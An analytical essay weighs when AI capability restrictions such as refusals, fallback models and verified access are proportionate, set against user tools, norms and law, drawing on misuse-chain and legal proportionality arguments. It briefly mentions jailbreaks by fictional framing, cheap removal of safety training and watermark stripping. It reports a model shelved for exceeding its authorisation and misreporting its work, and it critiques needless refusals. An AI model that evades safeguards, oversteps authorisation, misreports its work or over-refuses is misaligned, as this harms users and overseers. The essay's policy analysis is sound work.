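# When restricting AI capabilities is proportionate, compared with safety tools for users and social norms

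## Capability restrictions, safety tools and norms

People who build or regulate artificial intelligence have two ways to limit the harm that users do with it. They can withhold an ability, so that the system will not produce certain outputs or take certain actions, whatever the user wants. Or they can leave the ability in place and rely on warnings, user settings, social norms and the law. The choice is hard mainly because many abilities are dual-use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Misuse, in this debate, is the intentional use of an AI system to cause harm, while accidents and incompetence raise other problems.

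A defender needs a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a known security flaw, to check that a repair has worked, but an attacker can use the same code to break in. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the company's models handled a request for an exploit of a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 either stopped with a notice about possible cybersecurity risk, or declined to write the exploit and offered a scanner for affected versions instead. For a user whom OpenAI had vetted as a defender, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on, but declined to run it against a live machine. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a small set of approved partners, did that.

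Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, may pass a request for penetration testing (a staged attack on a system to find its weak points) to an older, less capable model. A developer could also answer the request, with or without a warning that breaking into other people's computers is a crime.

### Forms of capability restriction

A capability restriction is a measure that stops some or all people from getting a given kind of output or action from an AI system, whatever they choose. The forms run roughly from the most severe to the mildest:

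1. Not building. The developer stops, or never starts, the training that would produce the capability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists pauses in internal training among the ways the company paces its work.
2. Not releasing. The capability exists inside the company and outsiders do not get it, or get it late. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Misuse was not the stated reason. OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on how it told users about its own work, according to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws as FTC opens probe*. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, came out after a delay of some weeks, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* attributes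 to work on protections against both cyber misuse and unauthorised actions by the model.
3. Removing training data. Developers delete dangerous material before training so that the model never learns it, and release everything else.
4. Refusals and classifiers. Further training on examples teaches a model to decline certain requests. A classifier is a separate program that screens what the user types or what the model writes and blocks what it flags. The line can move from person to person: OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes training GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users whom the company has flagged as potentially high risk.
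5. Fallback. A flagged request goes to a weaker model, which answers it if its own safeguards allow. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the user sees a notice of the switch and a label on the answer. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a fallback can follow from text that the user never typed. Claude Fable 5, a more powerful sibling, does the same with flagged security, biology and chemistry requests, as The Hacker News (2026) reported.
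6. Verified access. People or organisations whose identity and purpose the developer has checked get fuller capabilities than everyone else.
7. Rate limits. A cap on how much one account can do in a given time costs almost nothing to someone who wants one picture, and a good deal to someone who wants fifty thousand.

The ranking is loose, because verified access in particular can mean very different things. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers. Individuals can apply to the lowest with a government photo ID and a description of their security work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The middle tier, for professional attack testing, takes only organisations, asks for evidence such as accreditation, and allows 75 users by default. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications to the top tier, which covers testing of systems such as power grids.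 All three tiers prohibit extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data.

Verified access to a model can fall far short of full access. In OpenAI's measurements, reported in Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), the standard GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of requests for advanced security work, the version for defenders at the first verified tier answered 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI kept for the second tier, answered 95%. The first tier had already removed the system-level guardrails around the model, so most of the refusals at that tier presumably came from the model's own training. According to Fortune (2026), only a small group of testers, including the US government and operators of critical infrastructure, initially got the full abilities of GPT-6 Astra.

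The items on the list also answer two separate questions, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) distinguishes. Its Capability Boundary is the most capable and autonomous system that anyone should build or deploy. Its Accessibility Boundary sets how widely systems at each level below that limit may be available, and on what terms. The paper argues that both are needed, because with only the first, everyone would get everything below the limit, including abilities that are dangerous in some hands, and with only the second, approved people would operate systems that nobody should operate.

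Some researchers want to build access rules into the model itself. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) points out that a developer without such a mechanism must either release a dual-use capability to everyone or lose its benefits. Ideally, each class of user would have a separately trained model. The paper's method, GRAM, isolates selected knowledge during training so that a developer can offer different capabilities to different people. In one test, the subjects to be isolated were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, and the model had 800 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, GRAM gave a better trade-off than filtering the data or trying to erase the knowledge afterwards.

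Most of these restrictions depend on the developer running the model on its own servers. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model's weights, the trained parameters that determine its output. The developer cannot limit how often someone uses a downloaded copy or check that person's identity. Users can also remove a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse* cites a study that undid the safety training of several models in Meta's open-weight Llama family for under $200. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review with advisers from 30 countries, reported that retraining on fewer than 100 examples can reverse attempts to make a finished model "unlearn" dangerous material. Filtering the data before training held up better, but it worked better against complex abilities, such as helping with weapons, than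 against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. Developers can also hardly be sure of catching every harmful document in datasets of that size. The most important decisions about restricting an open-weight model therefore come before its release.

### Tools, norms, law and resilience

A user-facing tool informs or protects people and leaves the choice with them. Examples include warnings, content settings, parental controls and labels on AI-generated pictures. Another example is the confirmation step in newer AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Bengio and colleagues noted that some developers make the agent wait until the user has approved its plan.

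A norm is a shared expectation about conduct that people uphold through approval and disapproval rather than through law or technical design. Security researchers have strong norms of reporting a flaw privately to the software's maker before publishing it, and of attacking only systems whose owners have agreed. AI developers have weaker norms. By late 2025 at least 12 AI companies had adopted voluntary frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models, but a study cited by Bengio and colleagues found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on measures for tracing AI content and worst on securing their model weights.

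Law mostly works by punishing harmful acts or attempts after the fact. It can also shift the cost of harm to whoever is best placed to prevent it. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives the example of credit cards: American law lets cardholders dispute unauthorised charges above $50, which gives banks a reason to invest in security. Law can also require capability restrictions, so the two approaches can overlap.

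Resilience is society's capacity to withstand, absorb and recover from harm, whatever its source. For example, a hospital that can restore its records from a backup the same day loses little in a ransomware attack, whether or not the attackers used a chatbot.

### The Misuse Chain

Anderljung and Hazell, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, developed the Misuse Chain, which shows where these measures act. It follows a misuse from the acquisition of a capability, through the harmful act and its effects, to society's response. (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel (2025) published a journal version, also called *Protecting society from AI misuse*.) One of their cases is spear phishing, in which a fraudster poses as someone the victim trusts to get a password or other sensitive information. For example, the fraudster might target a small firm's bookkeeper by posing as one of the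 firm's suppliers.

The fraudster first needs capabilities, only some of which come from AI. A language model can write the email, but the fraudster also needs facts about the bookkeeper and an email account that looks like the supplier's. A model developer can check customers against lists of known scammers, log suspicious requests, and limit users whose output keeps looking like phishing. An email provider can make lookalike accounts harder to open. But a good phishing email reads like an ordinary business email, so a filter strict enough to stop it will also stop honest mail. A motivated fraudster can also retrain a model to write it anyway. Some measures at this step only make misuse easier to deal with later, such as keeping records that let police trace a text to the account that produced it.

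Once a phishing email is sent to a bookkeeper, it does harm only if it arrives, the bookkeeper believes it, and the stolen password is enough to get in. A spam filter can block the email, and language models can help with the screening. The bookkeeper can phone the supplier it claims to come from. A login that also requires a code from a phone makes the stolen password nearly useless. Detecting AI-written text was a weaker defence in 2023, when an OpenAI classifier caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text.

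A theft through email fraud can lead to an investigation, a prosecution and perhaps a refund from the bank, as well as a new rule at the firm against changing payment details by email. Public bodies also change their procedures after misuse. In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early language model, to send 1,001 comments to an Idaho consultation on its Medicaid programme, and officials took them seriously until the student admitted it. The US government's portal for public comments later added CAPTCHAs, partly because of this.

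People who intervene later in the chain of misuse know more about what is happening. A bookkeeper's bank can see a midnight transfer to a new account, while the model's developer saw only a polite request for a letter about invoices. Anderljung and Hazell therefore expect later measures to be better targeted. They generally prefer such measures because nearly anything that hinders misuse also hinders legitimate use, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They make an exception where later measures do not work well enough. For example, little can be done to limit the harm from a nerve-gas attack once it has begun.

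### Telling the categories apart

Three questions separate the categories: who chooses the measure, whom it binds, and whether a person under it can override it.

| Measure | Who chooses | Whom it binds | Can a person override it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability restriction | Developer or government | All users, or all outside an approved group | Only by qualifying for access |
| User-facing tool | The user, or a parent for a child | The user or the child | Yes |
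| Norm | A community, over time | Its members | Yes, at the price of disapproval |
| Law | Legislators and courts | Everyone in the jurisdiction | Yes, at the risk of punishment |

Resilience is missing because it binds nobody.

The same product can fall into more than one category. For example, a filter on violent images may be on by default for adults, who can turn it off with one click. For them it is a safety tool, though the default matters because people who never open the settings keep the filter. For a fifteen-year-old whom the company doesn't allow to turn it off, the filter is a restriction. If adults must upload a passport before turning it off, it becomes verified access.

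Anthropic's fallback adds a user setting to a capability restriction. Users can turn off the automatic switch to a weaker model, but the stronger model still won't answer a flagged request as written. Instead, the conversation pauses, and the user can edit the message or manually send it to a weaker model.

A refusal is harder to classify when the user can reverse it with an explanation. For example, a chatbot may decline to write an exploit, then write it when the user says the server is their own. If nobody checks the explanation, a liar gets the exploit as easily as the owner does. The refusal is then closer to a safety tool than to a restriction, because it works much like a warning, making people stop and think and perhaps deterring the less determined. Clifford's examples of jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to break its own rules, include presenting a dangerous request as part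 of a script for a play, which uses the same mechanism dishonestly. If somebody does check the explanation, the arrangement is verified access. There is also a case for making refusals depend less on the user's explanation and more on the request. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that refusing by topic is too crude for security work, and proposes judging each prompt on several dimensions that bear on whether it helps attack or defence.

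The same safeguard can act as a safety tool or a capability restriction, depending on how people access the model. When GPT-6 Astra's safeguards flag an action in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may be asked to review it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). When they flag an action in a program that uses the API, the interface for software developers, the task stops.

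A watermark is a hidden pattern in a text, picture or recording that marks it as AI-made. If the user cannot remove it, it fails the test for a user tool, because the developer imposes it. It prevents only the making of unmarked copies, and it is a tool for people who later come across the material and want to know where it came from. Anderljung and Hazell count watermarks among measures at the capability step, and favour them because they barely affect legitimate use. However, Bengio and colleagues reported that fairly simple editing can remove, forge or degrade such marks.

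### The question and the camps

A capability restriction is proportionate if it works, is no heavier than it needs to be, and prevents more harm than it causes. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) applies nearly the same test, taken from law, to online platforms that block their users' AI agents. Views differ on when restrictions meet this test. One camp would leave capabilities open by default, give adults good tools, and penalise harmful acts. A second, which includes Anderljung and Hazell, also prefers to intervene at the later steps of the misuse chain, but would restrict capabilities where those steps fail, the harm is grave and a well-targeted restriction exists. Others doubt that access rules can ever be enough for the most capable systems and want a limit on what anyone builds. Much of the disagreement is factual, especially about whether an ability that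 one developer withholds stays out of reach and how many legitimate users a restriction turns away.

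## The argument for trusting users

The case for leaving capabilities open by default comes from computer scientists, lawyers, an OpenAI employee and a co-founder of a cryptocurrency platform. They wrote about different problems, some of them long before a chatbot could write an exploit, and they would not all accept each other's conclusions. Put together, their arguments rest on five premises:

1. Whether an output does harm depends mostly on context that the model cannot see.
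2. The benefits of an open capability are scattered and hard to foresee, so people who decide on restrictions undercount them.
3. The staff of a few companies should not decide what everyone else may make, and withholding capabilities concentrates power.
4. People should be able to do right by choice, and a machine that leaves them no alternative takes that away.
5. Tools for defence can spread as fast as dangerous abilities do.

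Each premise meets a serious objection, and the replies are not equally good.

### Context that the model cannot see

A phishing email like the one to the bookkeeper looks like ordinary mail because the harmful part is the attachment or linked page, which the fraudster has no reason to show the model. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, use this as their main example to argue that developers cannot build safety against misuse into a model. In their own small tests, language models wrote persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. A model could rule this out only by refusing to write emails at all.

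They find the same pattern in biology and in propaganda. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask concerns synthetic biology in general, such as how to keep cells alive in a laboratory, so the only way to ensure a model could not help would be to have it refuse all bioengineering questions. For propaganda, they cite research on vaccine hesitancy which found that true but misleading material on social media had 50 times the effect of false material. A propagandist can ask a scrupulously honest model for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading framing afterwards. Neither requires a jailbreak. The harm happens even when the model follows its rules, so better training would not prevent it.

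Narayanan and Kapoor, like Anderljung and Hazell, therefore prefer defences at the later steps, such as blacklists of dangerous web addresses. They also favour reviewing an account's past requests, because the hundreds of requests an account may have made reveal more than any one of them, and an attack that has already happened is evidence of what the user wanted. They count such reviews as a possible safety advantage of models that companies run on their own servers.

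Some outputs, though, are harmful in almost any context. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about sexual images of children, and think it is important to train models to refuse requests for them. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied that safety measures sometimes belong in the model, sometimes in the system around it and sometimes in the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements ruling out any of these are unhelpful. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor's essay already allowed for a few exceptions and denied that safety training is useless.

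Narayanan and Kapoor's essay first listed sexual images of people who had not consented as another kind of output that is bad in itself. They corrected this after a reader pointed out that a model has no way to tell whether the person depicted consented, so the general rule applies here too, and a developer can only block these images by blocking all intimate images. They still thought a blanket refusal was a worthwhile trade. Even when a model lacks the context to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, whether it should refuse depends on how much harm would come from wrongly allowing or refusing them.

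Let *p* be the share of requests of some kind that come from people who mean harm, *H* the harm averted by refusing one of them, and *B* the benefit an honest user loses when refused. If the model cannot tell the two groups apart, refusing everyone does more good than harm only when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*. Suppose one in a thousand people who ask for a business email is a fraudster. Stopping that fraudster would have to be worth more than 999 honest emails, and it isn't, particularly since fraudsters can write their own. For nude pictures of identifiable people, *p* is presumably much higher, *H* is large and *B* is small. For an app that only undresses people in photographs, *p* is close to 1.

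*H* has to count only the harm that the refusal prevents. Narayanan and Kapoor call the corresponding quantity marginal risk, the harm a system adds beyond what people could already do without it. In earlier work with a larger group of researchers, they found that open models added little risk through automated searches for software flaws but substantial risk through non-consensual sexual images. The finding on software flaws is from 2024, and it would be a mistake to apply it to models that write working exploits on request.

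The premise is also weaker for agents than for chatbots, which see little beyond a prompt. An agent that spends hours on a computer reads files, sees which machines it is probing and may handle the stolen passwords itself. A user can still lie to it about who owns the server, but it has much more evidence than the model that wrote the email. The argument is still a good reason not to restrict outputs that huge numbers of people want for ordinary purposes, but it doesn't justify supplying outputs that hardly anyone wants for a good purpose.

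### Benefits that nobody foresaw

In March 2025 OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and loosened its rules on what people could make. Jang (2025), who led the company's work on model behaviour, explained the change in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* as a move from blanket refusals in sensitive areas towards preventing real-world harm. Her three principles were that staff should trust users' creativity over their own assumptions, keep everyday value in view when they look at risks, and give weight to possibilities that nobody has imagined yet.

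Jang illustrates the second principle with memes. Staff would catch themselves asking whether anyone really needed better memes, given that someone could use them to hurt people. Jang thinks the question is badly framed because it makes a small, common pleasure justify itself against a hypothetical worst case. The third principle concerns what is lost by doing nothing. If a company withholds a capability, people never have the jokes and ideas it would have led to, and nobody complains about missing them. She mentions the phrase "invisible graveyards" for such losses but finds it too morbid.

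OpenAI did not want to judge who was famous enough to deserve protection as a public figure, so it created an opt-out list for anyone the model could depict. Because swastikas appear in history lessons and other cultural settings, it worked on better ways to detect hateful uses instead of banning them outright. It also stopped refusing requests to make a person in a picture heavier or to make their eyes look more Asian. Refusing them had implied that being heavy or looking Asian was offensive. It set tighter limits for users under 18.

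The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggested that OpenAI was also responding to Elon Musk's xAI, whose image generator had almost no restrictions, and to political pressure on AI companies to be "less woke". These motives don't make Jang's reasoning wrong, but they do mean that OpenAI had commercial reasons to notice benefits to its users more readily than harm to other people.

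The obvious reply to her is that people also fail to foresee harms. Narayanan and Kapoor give good evidence of this in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations, and its developers had evidently not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. Google seems never to have tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures. Neither failure did much damage, but two of the best-resourced companies in the world missed problems that look obvious in hindsight.

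The best argument for trusting users is that making a capability available reveals its uses and harms, so the company can adjust. Jang expects OpenAI's policies to change and doesn't count that as failure. If the company withholds the capability, it doesn't get this evidence, so a mistaken restriction can last for years without anyone finding out.

This answer works only if the harms are visible and the company can still undo them, or at least stop them. Refused users know at once what they have lost, and many say so publicly the same day, but a woman whose face someone has put into a fake picture may never learn that the picture exists, let alone which tool made it. Similarly, the opt-out list protects only people who have heard of it. Jang's undercounting argument is therefore strongest when the user gets the benefit and bears most of the risk, as with a joke, a school project or a picture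 of an imaginary place, and weakest when the output depicts or targets someone else.

### Who decides, and who holds the power

Jang's first principle is also an argument about authority. Employees of an AI company, she wrote, should not be the arbiters of what other people may create. Willison (2025), a programmer, agreed. He recalled that when OpenAI was the only company with models worth using, it felt as though San Francisco's values, which he shares, were being pushed on the whole world. By 2025 other organisations around the world could make such models, and he thought this had broken that dominance.

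His observation implies that the strength of the objection to refusals depends on how many alternatives there are. One company's refusal is a nuisance if five others will do the job, but a rule that binds every developer is more serious, whoever writes it. OpenAI's staff also still judge what counts as harm in the real world. That is a better question for them than what is in good taste, but it isn't a neutral one.

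Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, made a more sweeping argument about power. He was answering a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models, a supervisory authority to enforce them and perhaps licences for developers. Howard argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will do no harm, any more than they can guarantee it of a computer or a pen. A regulator who demands a guarantee forces developers to keep the full model to themselves and give the public only limited access. In his view, this widens the gap between insiders and everyone else, because whoever has the full model can retrain it, study it and use it to build the next one.

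If AI turns out to be enormously powerful, everyone who cares about money or power will try to get the full version. Some will steal it, or bribe or blackmail someone who has it. Others will train their own, at a cost Howard estimated at about $100 million, which large companies and most governments could afford. Ambitious people will seek jobs in the AI companies and the licensing body. The restriction would therefore stop few of the people it was meant to stop, while keeping the best models from ordinary people.

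Howard argues that if AI progress stalls, the rules will be unnecessary and will give some incumbents an unfair advantage, which he thinks society could live with. If progress continues, the rules will create a difference in power so large that he fears for society itself. He would instead regulate use, through liability for people who do harm, checks on high-risk applications such as medicine, disclosure when anyone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and better security at places like chemical laboratories.

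OpenAI therefore does not meet Howard's standard, however relaxed its policy on memes, because it offers the public a service but keeps the model. His argument also counts against verified access, since a scheme that gives the strongest tools to accredited organisations and turns away individuals is close to the world of "haves" and "have-nots" that he describes.

Parts of Howard's case have aged badly. He thought that nobody could enforce limits on training, since gamers around the world could pool their graphics cards the way volunteers once pooled computers to search for alien signals. AI development has since moved towards concentration without any help from regulators. According to Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), AI systems are getting bigger and moving into ever larger data centres, the few who can afford them may capture all of the economic value, and concentrated power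 could be the "default path". If that is right, restrictions are not the main cause of concentration, but the worry that they would add to it becomes more pressing. Howard also argued that there was plenty of time, citing a forecast, now weak evidence, that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%.

A developer who publishes a model's weights makes that decision for everyone its users may harm, and cannot take the weights back. Narayanan and Kapoor, who favour defences outside the model, acknowledge that these defences burden everyone. For example, people have to change how they judge videos because any video might now be AI-made, and this is only one of dozens of such adjustments. Narayanan and Kapoor think that developers ought morally to bear some of this burden, since they profit from the good uses, but that the law has no tool to make them do so.

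Withholding an AI capability settles in one place what everyone may do, while releasing it leaves later decisions to courts, schools, email providers and users, who can reach different answers and correct them. This difference is why a licensing law needs a much stronger justification than a company's own rules. But the argument for release is only half convincing, because restriction is easier to reverse. A company can lift a refusal next week, whereas nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

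### Doing right by choice

Lawrence Lessig, an American law professor, distinguished four things that regulate behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, meaning how the places people act in are built. Online, the architecture is code. The owner of a computer system can keep strangers out by relying on a law against trespass or by installing a password. *Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?* (Brownsword, 2006) quotes Lessig's remark that people obey code because they "can do nothing else". Brownsword, a British legal scholar, later called this way of governing "technological management".

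Rich (2013), in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, examined the government's version, which he calls an impossibility structure. It aims to make a crime practically impossible for everybody, whereas ordinary law makes it risky. For example, requiring an alcohol lock in every new car is an impossibility structure, while a court order that a convicted drunk driver must fit one is traditional crime control.

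Rich takes the benefits seriously. The harm never happens, nobody goes to prison, and the device treats everyone alike, which police and prosecutors do not always do. He also says plainly that there is no right to commit crime. Most of his worries are about people who are not criminals:

- Most crimes turn on intent or on circumstances that a device cannot measure, so it will also block lawful conduct. He would ask how often that happens and what kind of conduct is lost. Blocked speech matters a great deal, while a blocked recipe for a poison with no legitimate use matters very little.
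- Breaking a law is sometimes right. A driver may speed to get an injured person to hospital.
- Breaking a law can be the way to change it. The US Supreme Court struck down Virginia's ban on interracial marriage because Mildred and Richard Loving had broken it and challenged their convictions.
- Trials let the public see a law at work and argue about it. A device enforces the law out of sight, and people may not know that the government has removed an option.

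AI restrictions mostly fall outside Rich's definition, because companies impose them and because they remove one means of doing wrong without making the wrong impossible. A fraudster whom a chatbot turns away can still write the email himself or decide not to. But Rich's worries about everybody else apply well to AI restrictions. A user can at least see a refusal and object to it. When a developer deletes a subject from the training data, the model can't answer questions about it, and the user may never find out why.

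A deeper argument is that choosing matters in itself. Brownsword discusses this using *A Clockwork Orange*, Anthony Burgess's novel in which the state conditions a violent teenager, Alex, so that violence makes him ill. The prison chaplain protests that Alex has lost the power of moral choice. Brownsword largely agrees, but makes the softer claim that it is better for a person to choose what is right, for the right reason, than to be conditioned into it.

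Victims gain nothing from this. Brownsword acknowledges the problem, writing that "before there can be a moral life, there has to be life". He considers several compromises. The state could use technology only to catch offenders, but then it could not prevent a murder, and people who are certain to be caught would behave well out of fear. It could make only the gravest wrongs impossible, but those are where the moral choice means most. Or it could protect the victim instead of disabling the attacker, for example with a light flak jacket that leaves Alex free to attack and makes the attack harmless. But Brownsword anticipates the objection that Alex will not learn to do right unless he can do real wrong, and he reaches no firm answer.

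From the victim's side, the complaint that restrictions take away an offender's freedom to choose is hard to take seriously, and tools that protect potential victims look like the best option. Some already exist, such as login codes sent to a phone, which take no ability away from anybody. When such a tool is available, that is a strong reason to prefer it to restricting a capability. Without one, that freedom still weighs very little against the victim's injury.

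Rich came closer to a prohibition on perfect prevention in a newspaper article, which Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times* summarises. He accepted perfect prevention for strict-liability crimes, which need no guilty intent, but rejected it for most others because it would threaten freedom of thought. He was concerned there about technology that prevents crime by influencing what people think, which a chatbot does not do when it declines to draw something.

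### Defence that spreads as fast as attack

Much of the argument so far depends on who gains more from powerful tools. Howard would give everyone the best models because most people are not criminals and would use them to create and protect. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the security profession, after long debate, concluded that it is better for everyone to have offensive tools than for only attackers to have them. Both positions would be hard to defend if attackers gained more than defenders.

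Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, has worked on this premise more than anyone else here. In late 2023 he published *My techno-optimism*, an essay that Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Supporters of his programme, defensive acceleration or d/acc, try to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves without handing control to a central authority. The "d" can also stand for decentralised or differential. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) sorts these technologies into biological, physical, cyber and information defence. Cleaner indoor air, for example, protects against both natural and engineered viruses.

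Defenders do not have the advantage in every field. The security profession's conclusion is plausible for software because a company can send a repair to a million machines overnight. No comparable repair exists for a fake nude picture once classmates have seen it, and a new vaccine takes much longer than a software update. Buterin has said that one field in which attackers have the edge is not in itself a failure. That may be true for a civilisation as a whole, but if the field is biology, an attack could cause a pandemic.

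Howard's cleverer reply is that if AI could exploit a piece of laboratory equipment, it could also identify that equipment as a weak point, so defenders would know what to protect. He admits that securing every benchtop DNA printer would be a big job, but says it would be smaller and less invasive than controlling all the world's computers. However, fixing a weakness can take longer than finding it.

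Slow adoption of AI can favour attackers, at least for a while. A defence protects a hospital only after the hospital has adopted it, while an attacker can try a new tool without a committee's approval. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that new technology takes decades to change an economy because organisations adapt slowly. By one estimate they cite, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm, as in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor draw a more reassuring conclusion from this slowness, that society will have time to adjust.

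ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc* (2025) reported that, in addition to defence, Buterin proposed legal liability for the users, deployers and developers of AI. He also proposed a worldwide "soft pause" on industrial hardware that could cut available computing power by 90–99%, a far blunter measure than any refusal by an AI model. a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) carried an April 2026 podcast in which he and Guillaume Verdon, the head of Extropic, debated whether anyone can or should steer AI progress and how open source affects concentrated power.

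### How far the premises reach

A ban on capability restrictions would need a premise that holds for every capability, and none of these premises does. Their defenders make exceptions. Narayanan and Kapoor want refusals for sexual images of children, Jang wants tighter limits for minors, and Buterin would keep a way to slow down the world's computing hardware. Howard comes closest to supporting such a ban, since he opposes nearly all regulation of how developers build models. But he would allow governments to regulate high-risk uses, and some of those rules would stop people from getting a system to do what they want.

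A presumption against restriction is easier to defend than an absolute rule, and the premises support it to different degrees. Because the model doesn't know the context and benefits are undercounted, the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to restrict a widely used, ambiguous capability, whether that is a company or a legislature. The argument about power applies mainly to laws, licences and exclusive access, and only weakly to one company's refusals while competitors remain. The premise about defence has to be shown separately for each field. Where defenders are behind, it can even justify a temporary restriction while they catch up. The value of choosing to do right adds the least support, because most refusals leave that choice intact.

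Narayanan and Kapoor have kept the presumption but been more explicit about its limits. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they made resilience the main approach to catastrophic risks and warned that drastic interventions would backfire if AI turned out to be a normal technology like electricity. In 2026 they proposed a test that extraordinary interventions must pass, and allowed that some could.

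## What makes a restriction proportionate

A presumption against restricting AI capabilities is useful only if people know what would overturn it. Constitutional courts have long faced a similar problem when governments want to limit rights that are not absolute, such as free speech. Many courts use a four-step test called proportionality. The restriction must pursue a legitimate aim. It must help to achieve that aim (suitability). There must be no milder measure that would work as well (necessity). And the gain must justify the loss (balance).

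The proportionality test binds governments, so a user has no constitutional claim against OpenAI when ChatGPT refuses to provide an exploit. But its steps make sense for anyone who has power over what other people can do, and they separate questions that people tend to conflate when they argue about AI safety.

### The four steps

The leading Canadian case is the Supreme Court's *R. v. Oakes* (1986). At the time, courts had to presume that anyone caught with an illegal drug meant to traffic in it. Oakes argued that this violated his right to be presumed innocent. The Court accepted that fighting the drug trade was important enough to limit a right, but it struck the rule down because having a small amount of a drug doesn't show that someone means to sell it.

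Canadian courts have since refined what counts as a legitimate aim. According to the Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1*, a guide to the case law up to December 2024, the aim must be specific, must be the government's real aim when it acted, and can't simply restate the means. "Safety" would be too vague an aim for an AI restriction, and "stopping the model from writing exploits" only describes the restriction. "Reducing break-ins at organisations that are slow to repair their software" would do, because someone could check whether it happened. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* notes that some lawyers have traditionally treated the aim as part of suitability, not as a separate step.

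*Constitutional Rights and Proportionality* (2014), by the German legal theorist Robert Alexy, illustrates the other steps with cases from Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. One law required people who wanted only a falconry licence to pass a shooting test. The court found the law unsuitable because the test did nothing to promote the proper practice of falconry. Few laws fail this step, since almost any measure helps its aim a little. Canadian judges also set a low bar, asking only whether it is reasonable to suppose that the limit may help. OpenAI's old refusal to make a person in a picture look heavier might still have failed this step, since it is hard to say what harm it prevented.

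Necessity is much harder to satisfy. Germany once banned puffed-rice Easter rabbits and Santa Clauses because customers might mistake them for chocolate. The court struck down the ban because a label would have protected customers equally well and left the sweets on sale. Similarly, if the only worry about an AI-generated picture is that viewers will mistake it for a photograph, a label that they reliably see makes refusing to generate it unnecessary. But a label does little for a teenager depicted in a fake nude, because the picture can humiliate her even when everyone knows it is fake.

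Alexy compares only measures that work about equally well. A block usually stops more misuse than a warning, so on a strict reading most blocks would pass. The Canadian version is stricter in one respect, because a law can fail if a milder alternative achieves the aim "in a real and substantial manner", even without matching the law exactly. But the Department of Justice Canada also notes that a government need not accept a less effective option, and the two statements are in tension. In practice judges leave legislatures some room. Simon Fraser University's *The Oakes Test* traces this to a case from later in 1986, in which the Supreme Court allowed a reasonable margin, whereas *Oakes* had called for impairing a right "as little as possible".

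Sometimes the milder measure harms a different interest, and Alexy points out that comparing how restrictive the measures are can't settle the matter in such cases. Verified access turns away fewer people than a general refusal, but it requires users to hand over identity documents. Someone who cares more about privacy than about access to exploits could reasonably consider it the harsher measure.

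In the last step, balancing, Alexy grades the interference on each side as light, moderate or serious. He gives these grades the values 1, 2 and 4, so that the weight of an interference rises faster than its grade. For each side, he multiplies this value by the general importance of the right or goal and by the reliability of the factual assumptions, then divides one product by the other. If the result is above 1, the interest in the numerator takes priority.

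His main example is a satirical magazine, *Titanic*, which called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A lower court awarded him 12,000 marks. The Constitutional Court considered the award a serious interference with free speech (4). It thought the "born murderer" joke did him moderate harm at most (2), since the magazine had made similar silly jokes about several other people. If the other factors are equal, dividing interference by harm gives 4/2 = 2, and the magazine won on that point. The court classed the word "cripple" as serious harm (4), which gives 4/4 = 1, a stalemate, and let the lower court's decision against the magazine stand.

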